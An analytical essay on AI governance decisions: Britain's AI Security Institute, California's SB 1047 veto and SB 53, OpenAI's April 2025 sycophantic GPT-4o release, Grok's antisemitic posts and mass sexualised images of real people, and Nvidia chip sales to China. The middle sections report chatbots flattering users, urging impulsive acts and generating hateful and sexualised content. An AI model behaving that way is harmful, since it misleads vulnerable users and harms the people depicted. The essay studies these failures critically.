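The institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries have formed similar institutes.

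The institute's access still depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Both statements can be true, because companies can choose which models to share. The institute also often keeps its results private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company changed a model because of them.

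Andy Burnham seemed to have little interest in AI when he became prime minister in July 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as calling it a "largely peripheral" issue for him at first. Yet in October his government gave the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). By then the institute evidently had enough support in Whitehall to grow without much personal attention from the prime minister.

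In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Within days, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read that passage to MPs, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes it. Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. He also asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

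Henry de Zoete, one of the letter's two signatories, had helped set up the institute under Sunak and became its director in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. Burnham might have acted after the cyberattack anyway, but because of a decision made three years earlier, he had a team of specialists in government who could tell him what the leading models could do.

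The summits changed more than the institute did. Sunak could give a British institute a budget and staff, but he could not set another government's agenda. Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host AI safety summits but would decide the content themselves. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California's bill would have imposed legal duties, whereas Sunak had relied on agreements. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to cover only the largest models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them.

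SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included similar damage by a model that acted with little human supervision and in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that set out tests for critical harms and the conditions for a shutdown. The bill would also have banned the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

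The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Wiener's argument that governments had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then "wringing our hands". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with some prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the industry's global centre. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

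Wiener made large concessions in August 2024. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that legislators dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but kept a supervisory Board of Frontier Models.

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute. The Assembly vote on 28 August was closer, with 48 of the 80 members in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Overriding a veto in the Assembly takes a two-thirds majority, or 54 votes, so the bill's supporters would have been six short even if everyone who voted for it had also voted to override.

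### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky.

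Newsom rejected some of the industry's arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing. The same day, he announced that a group of experts would help the state develop its approach. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

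The group's report recommended more transparency and disclosure from AI developers. Wiener put parts of it into a new bill, SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. So unless Newsom changed his mind, his objection to singling out the largest models can't have been decisive. His other objection, that SB 1047 would impose strict standards on harmless uses, fits the two decisions better, because having to publish a document restricts a developer much less than a ban on release does.

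### What came back a year later

The table compares the main provisions of the two bills. The SB 53 details come from summaries by Mayer Brown (*California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025) and ZwillGen, and from the California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Effect of the veto |
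|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety policy | required before training, with a redacted copy made public | developers must publish a framework | delayed, in a weaker form |
| Reports of safety incidents | to the attorney general | to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days or sometimes 24 hours | delayed |
| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | yes | delayed |
| Plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute | yes | yes | delayed |
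| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | yes | no | removed |
| Ability to shut a model down | yes | no | removed |
| Yearly outside audit | from 2026 | no | removed |
| Board of Frontier Models | yes | no | removed |
| Checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model | yes | no | removed |

The provisions that SB 53 revived from the vetoed bill mostly require companies to disclose information. SB 53 left out those that would have stopped a release or brought in an outsider to check the company's work, though a later legislature could still add them. It also created some new duties for companies, such as sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state.

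The most important difference between SB 53 and SB 1047 is how they treat a company's safety policy. Under SB 53 a company can rewrite its own policy, but under SB 1047 the policy would have had to meet a separate legal duty to take reasonable care against critical harms. Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause, but the duty would have remained, and an auditor would have checked what Anthropic did instead.

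It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have made any particular model safer, because that would have depended on what courts counted as an unreasonable risk and whether the attorney general was willing to sue some of the state's richest companies. The effect of the audits would have been more predictable, because they would have happened every year even if nothing had gone wrong.

### Would another governor have signed?

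Newsom alone could sign or veto the bill, and he could also have let it become law without his signature. The main structural explanation for his choice is the industry's importance to California. Its companies and their employees pay a large share of the state's taxes, and any governor would have worried about driving them away. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) describes him as siding with most, though not all, of Silicon Valley.

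But the same companies were in California a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53. Their influence explains the content of that law better than it explains the veto, since the provisions that were dropped were mostly the ones that would have burdened them most. Newsom's stated view that the law should follow expert advice leads to much the same result, because the experts recommended transparency. He also chose the experts, so their advice is not independent evidence of what he would otherwise have done.

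The most likely alternative to Newsom was another Democrat, and Democrats were divided over the bill. Most Democratic legislators had voted for it, while several Democrats in Congress wanted it stopped. This fits well with Byman and Pollack's hypothesis that individuals matter most when pressures conflict. A governor whose views were closer to Wiener's could have signed the bill with the legislature's support, and one who shared Newsom's doubts could have vetoed it without fear of an override. The veto therefore probably depended more on Newsom than holding an AI summit did on Sunak, though there is no record of what any particular rival would have done.

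### Why one decision lasted longer

A prime minister who closed the AI Security Institute would lose its specialists, its access to unreleased models and its agreements with other governments, and would save only about £66 million a year. Starmer and Burnham each had reasons to keep it that were unrelated to Sunak. Starmer's ministers did drop the institute's work on bias, which had fewer defenders in the new government.

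Newsom's veto created nothing comparable to defend, and Wiener could and did write another bill the next year. The working group did more to shape the law, because its report gave the governor and the legislature something both could support. SB 53 passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes for it in the Assembly. Both counts are above two-thirds. The veto has lasted for the provisions that did not return, because the companies that would have had to obey them still have reason to oppose them.

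The American institute announced during the Bletchley summit also survived a change of government and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the New York Times puts its 2026 funding at about $10 million, a small fraction of what Britain spends on its institute. Sunak's decision would have mattered much less if his successors had funded the British institute as poorly.

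## Two release decisions that went wrong at OpenAI and xAI

Sunak and Newsom got roughly what they chose, but some decisions have results that their makers didn't want. In those cases, actor dispensability depends on whether someone else in the post would have made the same mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages in July 2025 and produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people around New Year 2026. OpenAI published a detailed account of its error, while the evidence about xAI comes mostly from former employees, lawsuits and Musk's own posts.

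### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated its personality every few months. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and engineers adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves but had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

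The finished model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI had run four kinds of test on the update.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | maths, coding, chat and personality | generally good |
| Safety evaluations | mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | good |
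| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | which answers users preferred and how often they came back | users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | how the model felt to talk to | some said it felt "slightly off" |

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported this after *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

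Accounts differ on how clearly staff warned their managers. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the managers had a specific warning about the problem.

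OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who made the final choice. Sam Altman announced the update on X and praised its personality.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company decided to withdraw it. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

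### Would another manager have released it?

Most managers with the same results probably would have released the update. Three of the four tests favoured it, and the fourth, the expert testers' review, produced an impression that was hard to quantify. Under OpenAI's rules, a safety evaluation could block a launch but the expert testers could not, so a manager who sided with them would have had to justify overruling the data.

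The data were weaker evidence than they looked, however, because people who enjoy flattery will give a flattering model good ratings. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw of this kind, and that users like 80% of the flawed updates and 90% of the sound ones. A good A/B result lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9%. If expert testers object to 60% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones, their objection raises the chance from 9% to 23%. These figures are invented, but they show how a hesitant comment from a few people can be more informative than a favourable test on many. A manager who saw this might have waited a week, since the delay would have done little harm.

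Turley had also helped decide which numbers OpenAI tracked. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial with colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. Turley had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, and OpenAI was hiring many people from technology companies with similar habits, so another head of ChatGPT would probably have introduced similar measures. A safety researcher in the job might not have, but OpenAI was less likely to appoint one to run a product with hundreds of millions of users.

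The April release changed less than the publicity suggested. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman acknowledged on X had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. It remained in use for months. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute these cases to an update that was available for less than a week, and some of the conversations began before it. If flattery contributed to them, the decision to keep the March version mattered more than the April release, and OpenAI made that decision knowing about the problem.

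### The rules OpenAI changed

In its first, shorter explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later it announced changes to how it approves updates:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the approval process.
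- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- The company will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first rule addresses the mistake most directly because it gives testers' judgement a formal role in release decisions. Someone must still decide that a doubt is serious enough to stop a release. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, flattered users less and handled mental health problems better. But OpenAI's reason for preferring a pleasing model was still as strong as before the rules changed. In October, Turley told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

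### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Developers steer a chatbot partly through a system prompt, a set of written instructions it receives before every conversation. Changing a few words can alter its behaviour for all users at once, so one employee can have a large effect. In February 2025, xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a single employee who had come from OpenAI for a change that stopped Grok from using sources that mentioned Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025).

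On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had been "improved" significantly. Over the same weekend, xAI added a line to its published instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Within days Grok was praising Hitler. In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers complained to Musk that Grok had also repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

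xAI's first response, on 8 July, was that it was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the statement). Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company later apologised and gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* sets out its explanation that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Others led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

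Even if xAI restored the old instruction by accident, somebody there must have written it deliberately at some point. The new line added that weekend was similar, and nobody has shown that it was an accident. Both fit Musk's public complaints about "woke" chatbots, but none of this establishes that he wrote or ordered either instruction. Employees who knew his opinions could have written them without asking him.

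### Sexualised images of real people

Grok's second failure took longer to develop. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, is based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it. That had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone.

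Staff at X, the social network that Musk had merged with xAI, repeatedly warned their managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, while rivals such as OpenAI had dozens. In December, three senior employees who worked on safety or the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving.

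That month xAI built its editing tool into X, letting anyone with an account reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it in public. In late December users began asking it to put women in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied more than 20,000 of Grok's images from an overlapping period. It found that 53% of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

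xAI's own usage policy banned pornographic likenesses of real people and any sexualisation of children. An employee replied to a complaint on 1 January that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. Otherwise the company was silent for days. The "apology" that many people saw was text that Grok produced because a user asked for one, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) pointed out.

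On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but left it free in the separate Grok app (Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026)). On 14 January it announced that it had blocked users on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. PBS reported that some of the new restrictions applied only where such images are illegal, and that the app could still make explicit images. In early February Reuters found that Grok would produce sexualised images even when told that the subject had not consented (reported in NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*). In June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website (reported in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)).

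### What regulators did

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom (Britain's media regulator), the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. By October, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. It also said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because British online safety law only partly covers chatbots. The company nevertheless agreed to restrict the app in Britain after talks with Ofcom.

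The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Also in early December, an EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent came into force. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the outcry over Grok prompted the ban. The ban applies to every company, so it may outlast any penalty for X.

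French prosecutors pursued Musk personally. Police searched X's Paris office in February, Musk failed to appear for questioning in April, and in May the public prosecutor asked judges to place him under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In the United States, Baltimore sued in March, and in November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Virginia's attorney general argued that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", and cited a published instruction for Grok to "assume good intent". SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, replied that such images had no place in Grok and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

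### How much of this was Musk's doing?

Two more sources concern Musk's own role. Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, draws on people who knew the company from inside. Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* summarises the claims in a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer.

| Claim about Musk | Evidence | Strength |
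|---|---|---|
| He promoted Grok's "spicy mode" and reposted bikini pictures, including one of himself | his public posts | direct |
| He pressed staff to raise "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok | two people quoted by Siddiqui and colleagues | testimony, anonymous |
| He was "really unhappy" at a staff meeting about limits on the image generator | one person quoted by Gold | testimony, anonymous and unconfirmed |
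| He messaged engineers to make Grok more "based", roughly meaning less afraid to offend | Ashley St. Clair, quoted by Siddiqui and colleagues | testimony from a named witness in a custody dispute with him |
| He told xAI to obey the law and test its models properly | Kim's lawsuit, in Mint | allegation, not tested in court |
| He ordered the instructions of July 2025 | none beyond the timing and his known views | inferred |
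| He chose to put the editing tool on X without stronger safeguards | none beyond his control of the company | inferred |

Kim's account differs from the rest because he blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety at xAI until February 2026. *Is Grok unsafe?* in Financial Express reports Kim's allegations that Ba defied Musk's safety directives, said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one, and tried, until Musk intervened, to avoid tests that EU law required. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present his safety findings. Kim is suing Musk's companies, so he has little reason to flatter Musk, although his case may be stronger if he was following Musk's stated policy. If the allegations are true, xAI's product did not always reflect Musk's formal instructions.

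Both accounts could be accurate. An owner can tell staff to test properly and also complain about restrictions, praise edgy content and ask every week how long people are using the chatbot. Staff then have to guess which matters more to him. The size of the safety team is a fairly good clue to what they concluded, since a company that assigns two or three people to preventing major harms has not made it a priority. This kind of influence leaves no written order, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that Musk was uninvolved. The claim that he influenced staff this way is also hard to disprove, because almost anything they do can be explained as an attempt to please him. Sworn testimony and internal messages from the lawsuits may eventually help, as they did with Altman's dismissal.

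Timing is only a rough check on Musk's influence. Weeks before he left his government post in May 2025, staff were warned that their work would include sexual content, so the change had begun before he was constantly at xAI's offices. But he had owned the company all along, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe him as a visible presence there from early spring.

The best evidence about the images shows how slowly xAI stopped them, and it doesn't depend on anonymous witnesses. Musk knew of the complaints by 3 January, when he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. He could have had the tool switched off that day. The first restriction came six days later and didn't apply to paying users. Switching Grok off at the end of 3 January would have prevented about 10,000 of the estimated 23,000 images that appeared to show children,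 if it was making them at a steady rate. During those weeks Musk also celebrated Grok's rise in the app rankings. He later said he was "not aware of any naked underage images", and nothing suggests he wanted Grok to make pictures of children. The error was to allow sexual images of real people and rely on punishing users afterwards, despite warnings about what would follow.

Musk founded and controls xAI, so there is no obvious replacement to compare him with. The nearest comparison is the heads of rival companies, most of which placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people. Those limits were loosening, and in October 2025 OpenAI had announced erotic conversations for adults. xAI also had more to gain from breaking the limits, because Grok was far behind ChatGPT. Grok's daily downloads rose by 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same part of December. A hired chief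 executive under that pressure might well have allowed more sexual content, but would have had to defend the legal risk to a board that could dismiss them, which Musk did not. SpaceX later put the risk from Grok at more than €460 million.

At OpenAI, a different manager with the same tests and approval rules would probably have made the same release decision. At xAI, a different owner would probably have employed more safety staff and shut the tool down sooner. That judgement is based on Musk's control of the company and his public conduct, not on proof that he ordered the launch.

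## Donald Trump, Jensen Huang and the sale of AI chips to China

Jensen Huang, who co-founded and runs the chip designer Nvidia, needs the American government's permission to sell his company's best AI chips in China, whereas Elon Musk needed no one's permission to loosen Grok's limits. In 2025 Donald Trump's administration blocked sales of one chip, the H20, allowed them again three months later, and then approved a much stronger one, the H200. Huang lobbied for these sales and became close to Trump, so their relationship is one possible explanation for the change.

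### Why the United States restricts chip sales

Companies train and run frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, and Nvidia dominates the market for them. Feith (2026), a former national security official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power would probably decide the AI competition between the United States and China. China has excellent engineers and plenty of energy, but its best AI chips are much less capable than American ones. The historian Chris Miller points out in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that the chips are also useful for defence and intelligence.

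Chip sales could also affect how carefully companies develop AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions without falling behind. Slowing Chinese developers might therefore give American ones more time to test their systems, if they chose to use it for that.

In October 2022 Joe Biden's administration banned unlicensed sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and restricted the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. The most powerful of these by 2025 was the H20. In October 2023 the government extended the ban to chips shipped to other countries for companies headquartered in China. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the new rule didn't expressly stop those companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres.

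### Four decisions in 2025

Pressure grew to ban the H20 too after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an unexpectedly good chatbot in January 2025. DeepSeek had used H20s among other chips. In February, the senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. Chinese companies expected controls and bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year.

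On 4 April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. Citing two unnamed sources, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House then shelved limits on the H20 that had been months in preparation. One of the sources said that Nvidia had promised to invest in American data centres. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump that evening. A third unnamed source gave a more ordinary reason for delay, a staff shortage at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls.

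The reprieve lasted a few weeks at most, whether or not Huang had won Trump over at Mar-a-Lago. Later in April, Nvidia disclosed that the government had blocked H20 sales to China and that the company would take a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

In July Huang met Trump at the White House, and within days the administration said it would license the H20 after all. The timing suggests Huang persuaded him, but American and Chinese negotiators were also working out a trade truce that summer, which may also explain the decision. The two men's bargaining over money is better documented. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. He told reporters he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down.

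In early December, Huang confirmed that he had discussed export rules with Trump that day, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Boak (2025), in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*, took the approval as a sign of Huang's growing power and closeness to the president. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that it also followed a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Nobody has shown that Huang's lobbying changed Trump's mind.

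This time the government took a 25% share, which it collected as a tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China for the tariff to apply. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing licences for such chips by default and began to review each application individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. For example, exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips.

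Nvidia and its customers had a chance to comment on these terms. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that he had passed comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies to American officials. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports his testimony and says it is unclear whether the officials accepted any of the suggested changes.

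Warren has suggested that money explains the administration's decisions. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, she cited $1 million from Huang for Trump's inauguration, $1 million for the dinner, and $25 million that Nvidia had pledged for a White House ballroom. She also said that Trump owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But donations can give donors access without changing a decision, and the block on the H20 came after the dinner. The New Republic's *Trump Scrambles to Control Nvidia Leadership as Scandal Balloons* reports that Trump's financial disclosures show he bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia stock in 2026. That purchase came too late to have motivated the H200 approval, though any shares he already owned could have.

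### Rare earths, Nvidia's size and Trump's officials

China produces about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets for cars and weapons. In 2025 it retaliated against Trump's tariffs by stopping rare earth exports, and some American and European industries came to a halt. The United States agreed to loosen several export controls to restore supplies. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher quoted by Gordon, considers the H20 licences part of that agreement.

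Any president would have had to offer China something when American carmakers and arms manufacturers were running out of magnets. But Trump had helped create that pressure, because his own tariffs had provoked China to cut off the supply. The rare-earth shortage also explains the H20 reversal better than the H200 approval. In August, Chinese officials had warned some companies off the H20, which gave little sign that they would make concessions for a stronger chip. They may still have valued the end of a ban they considered hostile.

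Nvidia's economic weight is another possible explanation. The company was worth $4.5 trillion when Trump approved the H200. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the board reinstated Huang in November 2026 after a brief absence, Nvidia's shares rose by about 34% in a morning and helped lift the S&P 500 by 5%. Any president would take calls from the head of such a company. However, Nvidia was also enormous in April 2025, when the government blocked the H20. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (The Straits Times) reports that the company later asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China and never got permission.

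Some of Trump's officials also supported the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that selling China enough chips would get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in August that he didn't want Chinese technology to become the world's standard. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that, before the H200 decision, officials hoped the sales would slow China's progress towards making its own chips while the United States withheld Nvidia's newest chips.

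Huang had been making much the same argument and may have persuaded the officials, or they may have come to it on their own. Lutnick and Bessent also spoke after the administration had decided to license the H20. Since Trump could dismiss either of them, they had reason to defend his policy whatever they had advised.

### Would another president have approved the sales?

Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China under Biden, so Trump's July reversal restored an earlier policy. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, she might have kept allowing those sales or, after DeepSeek's success, banned them. But Biden's rules barred the H200, and his administration was still tightening controls when it left office, so a Harris administration would probably have refused to license that chip. Biden's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited exports to many other countries,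 but Trump's officials abandoned it in May 2025.

Many Republicans also wanted tighter controls. Besides Hawley, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected in August 2025 to licensing technology that would improve China's AI. John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped Huang's briefing for Republican senators that December, though Fortune (2025) reported that Mike Rounds of South Dakota found it "very healthy". A year later Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, the door "must be slammed shut". Scott's remark is weaker evidence of Republican support for controls than Moolenaar's objection, because by then Huang was at the centre of a scandal and few politicians wanted to defend him.

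Members of Congress can also oppose chip sales more easily than a president can. A Republican president would have had to weigh the sales against access to rare earths and the effect on the stock market. Congress considered limits on chip exports in its 2025 defence bill but did not enact them, which Warren blames on Huang's lobbying.

Trump's first administration had also argued for restricting China's access to technology, so his character alone can't explain why he later approved the H200 sales. By 2025 he had different advisers, was fighting a bigger trade war and was friends with the chief executive of Nvidia, which had become far more valuable. The approval probably depended on Trump, since most of the people who might have held his office would have refused it, but it is less certain that it depended on Huang.

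### How many chips reached China

The H20 reversal led to few sales. Chinese officials warned companies doing government-related work to avoid Nvidia's chips, state media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had security risks. Wang predicted that private companies would buy the chips anyway. But in December 2025, five months after the reversal, Rounds said Nvidia was selling no chips in China.

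The H200 did only somewhat better. In January 2026 China agreed to import several hundred thousand, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By mid-May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). That week Trump picked Huang up in Alaska on the way to a summit in Beijing. Some chips got through in the following months. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* gives the fullest account of what happened to the rest.

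| Quantity | Figure | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that the United States approved for Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 | nearly 900,000 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| H200s that Beijing might let companies buy, as of July 2026 | possibly fewer than 200,000 | The Information, a technology publication |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 | two unnamed people |
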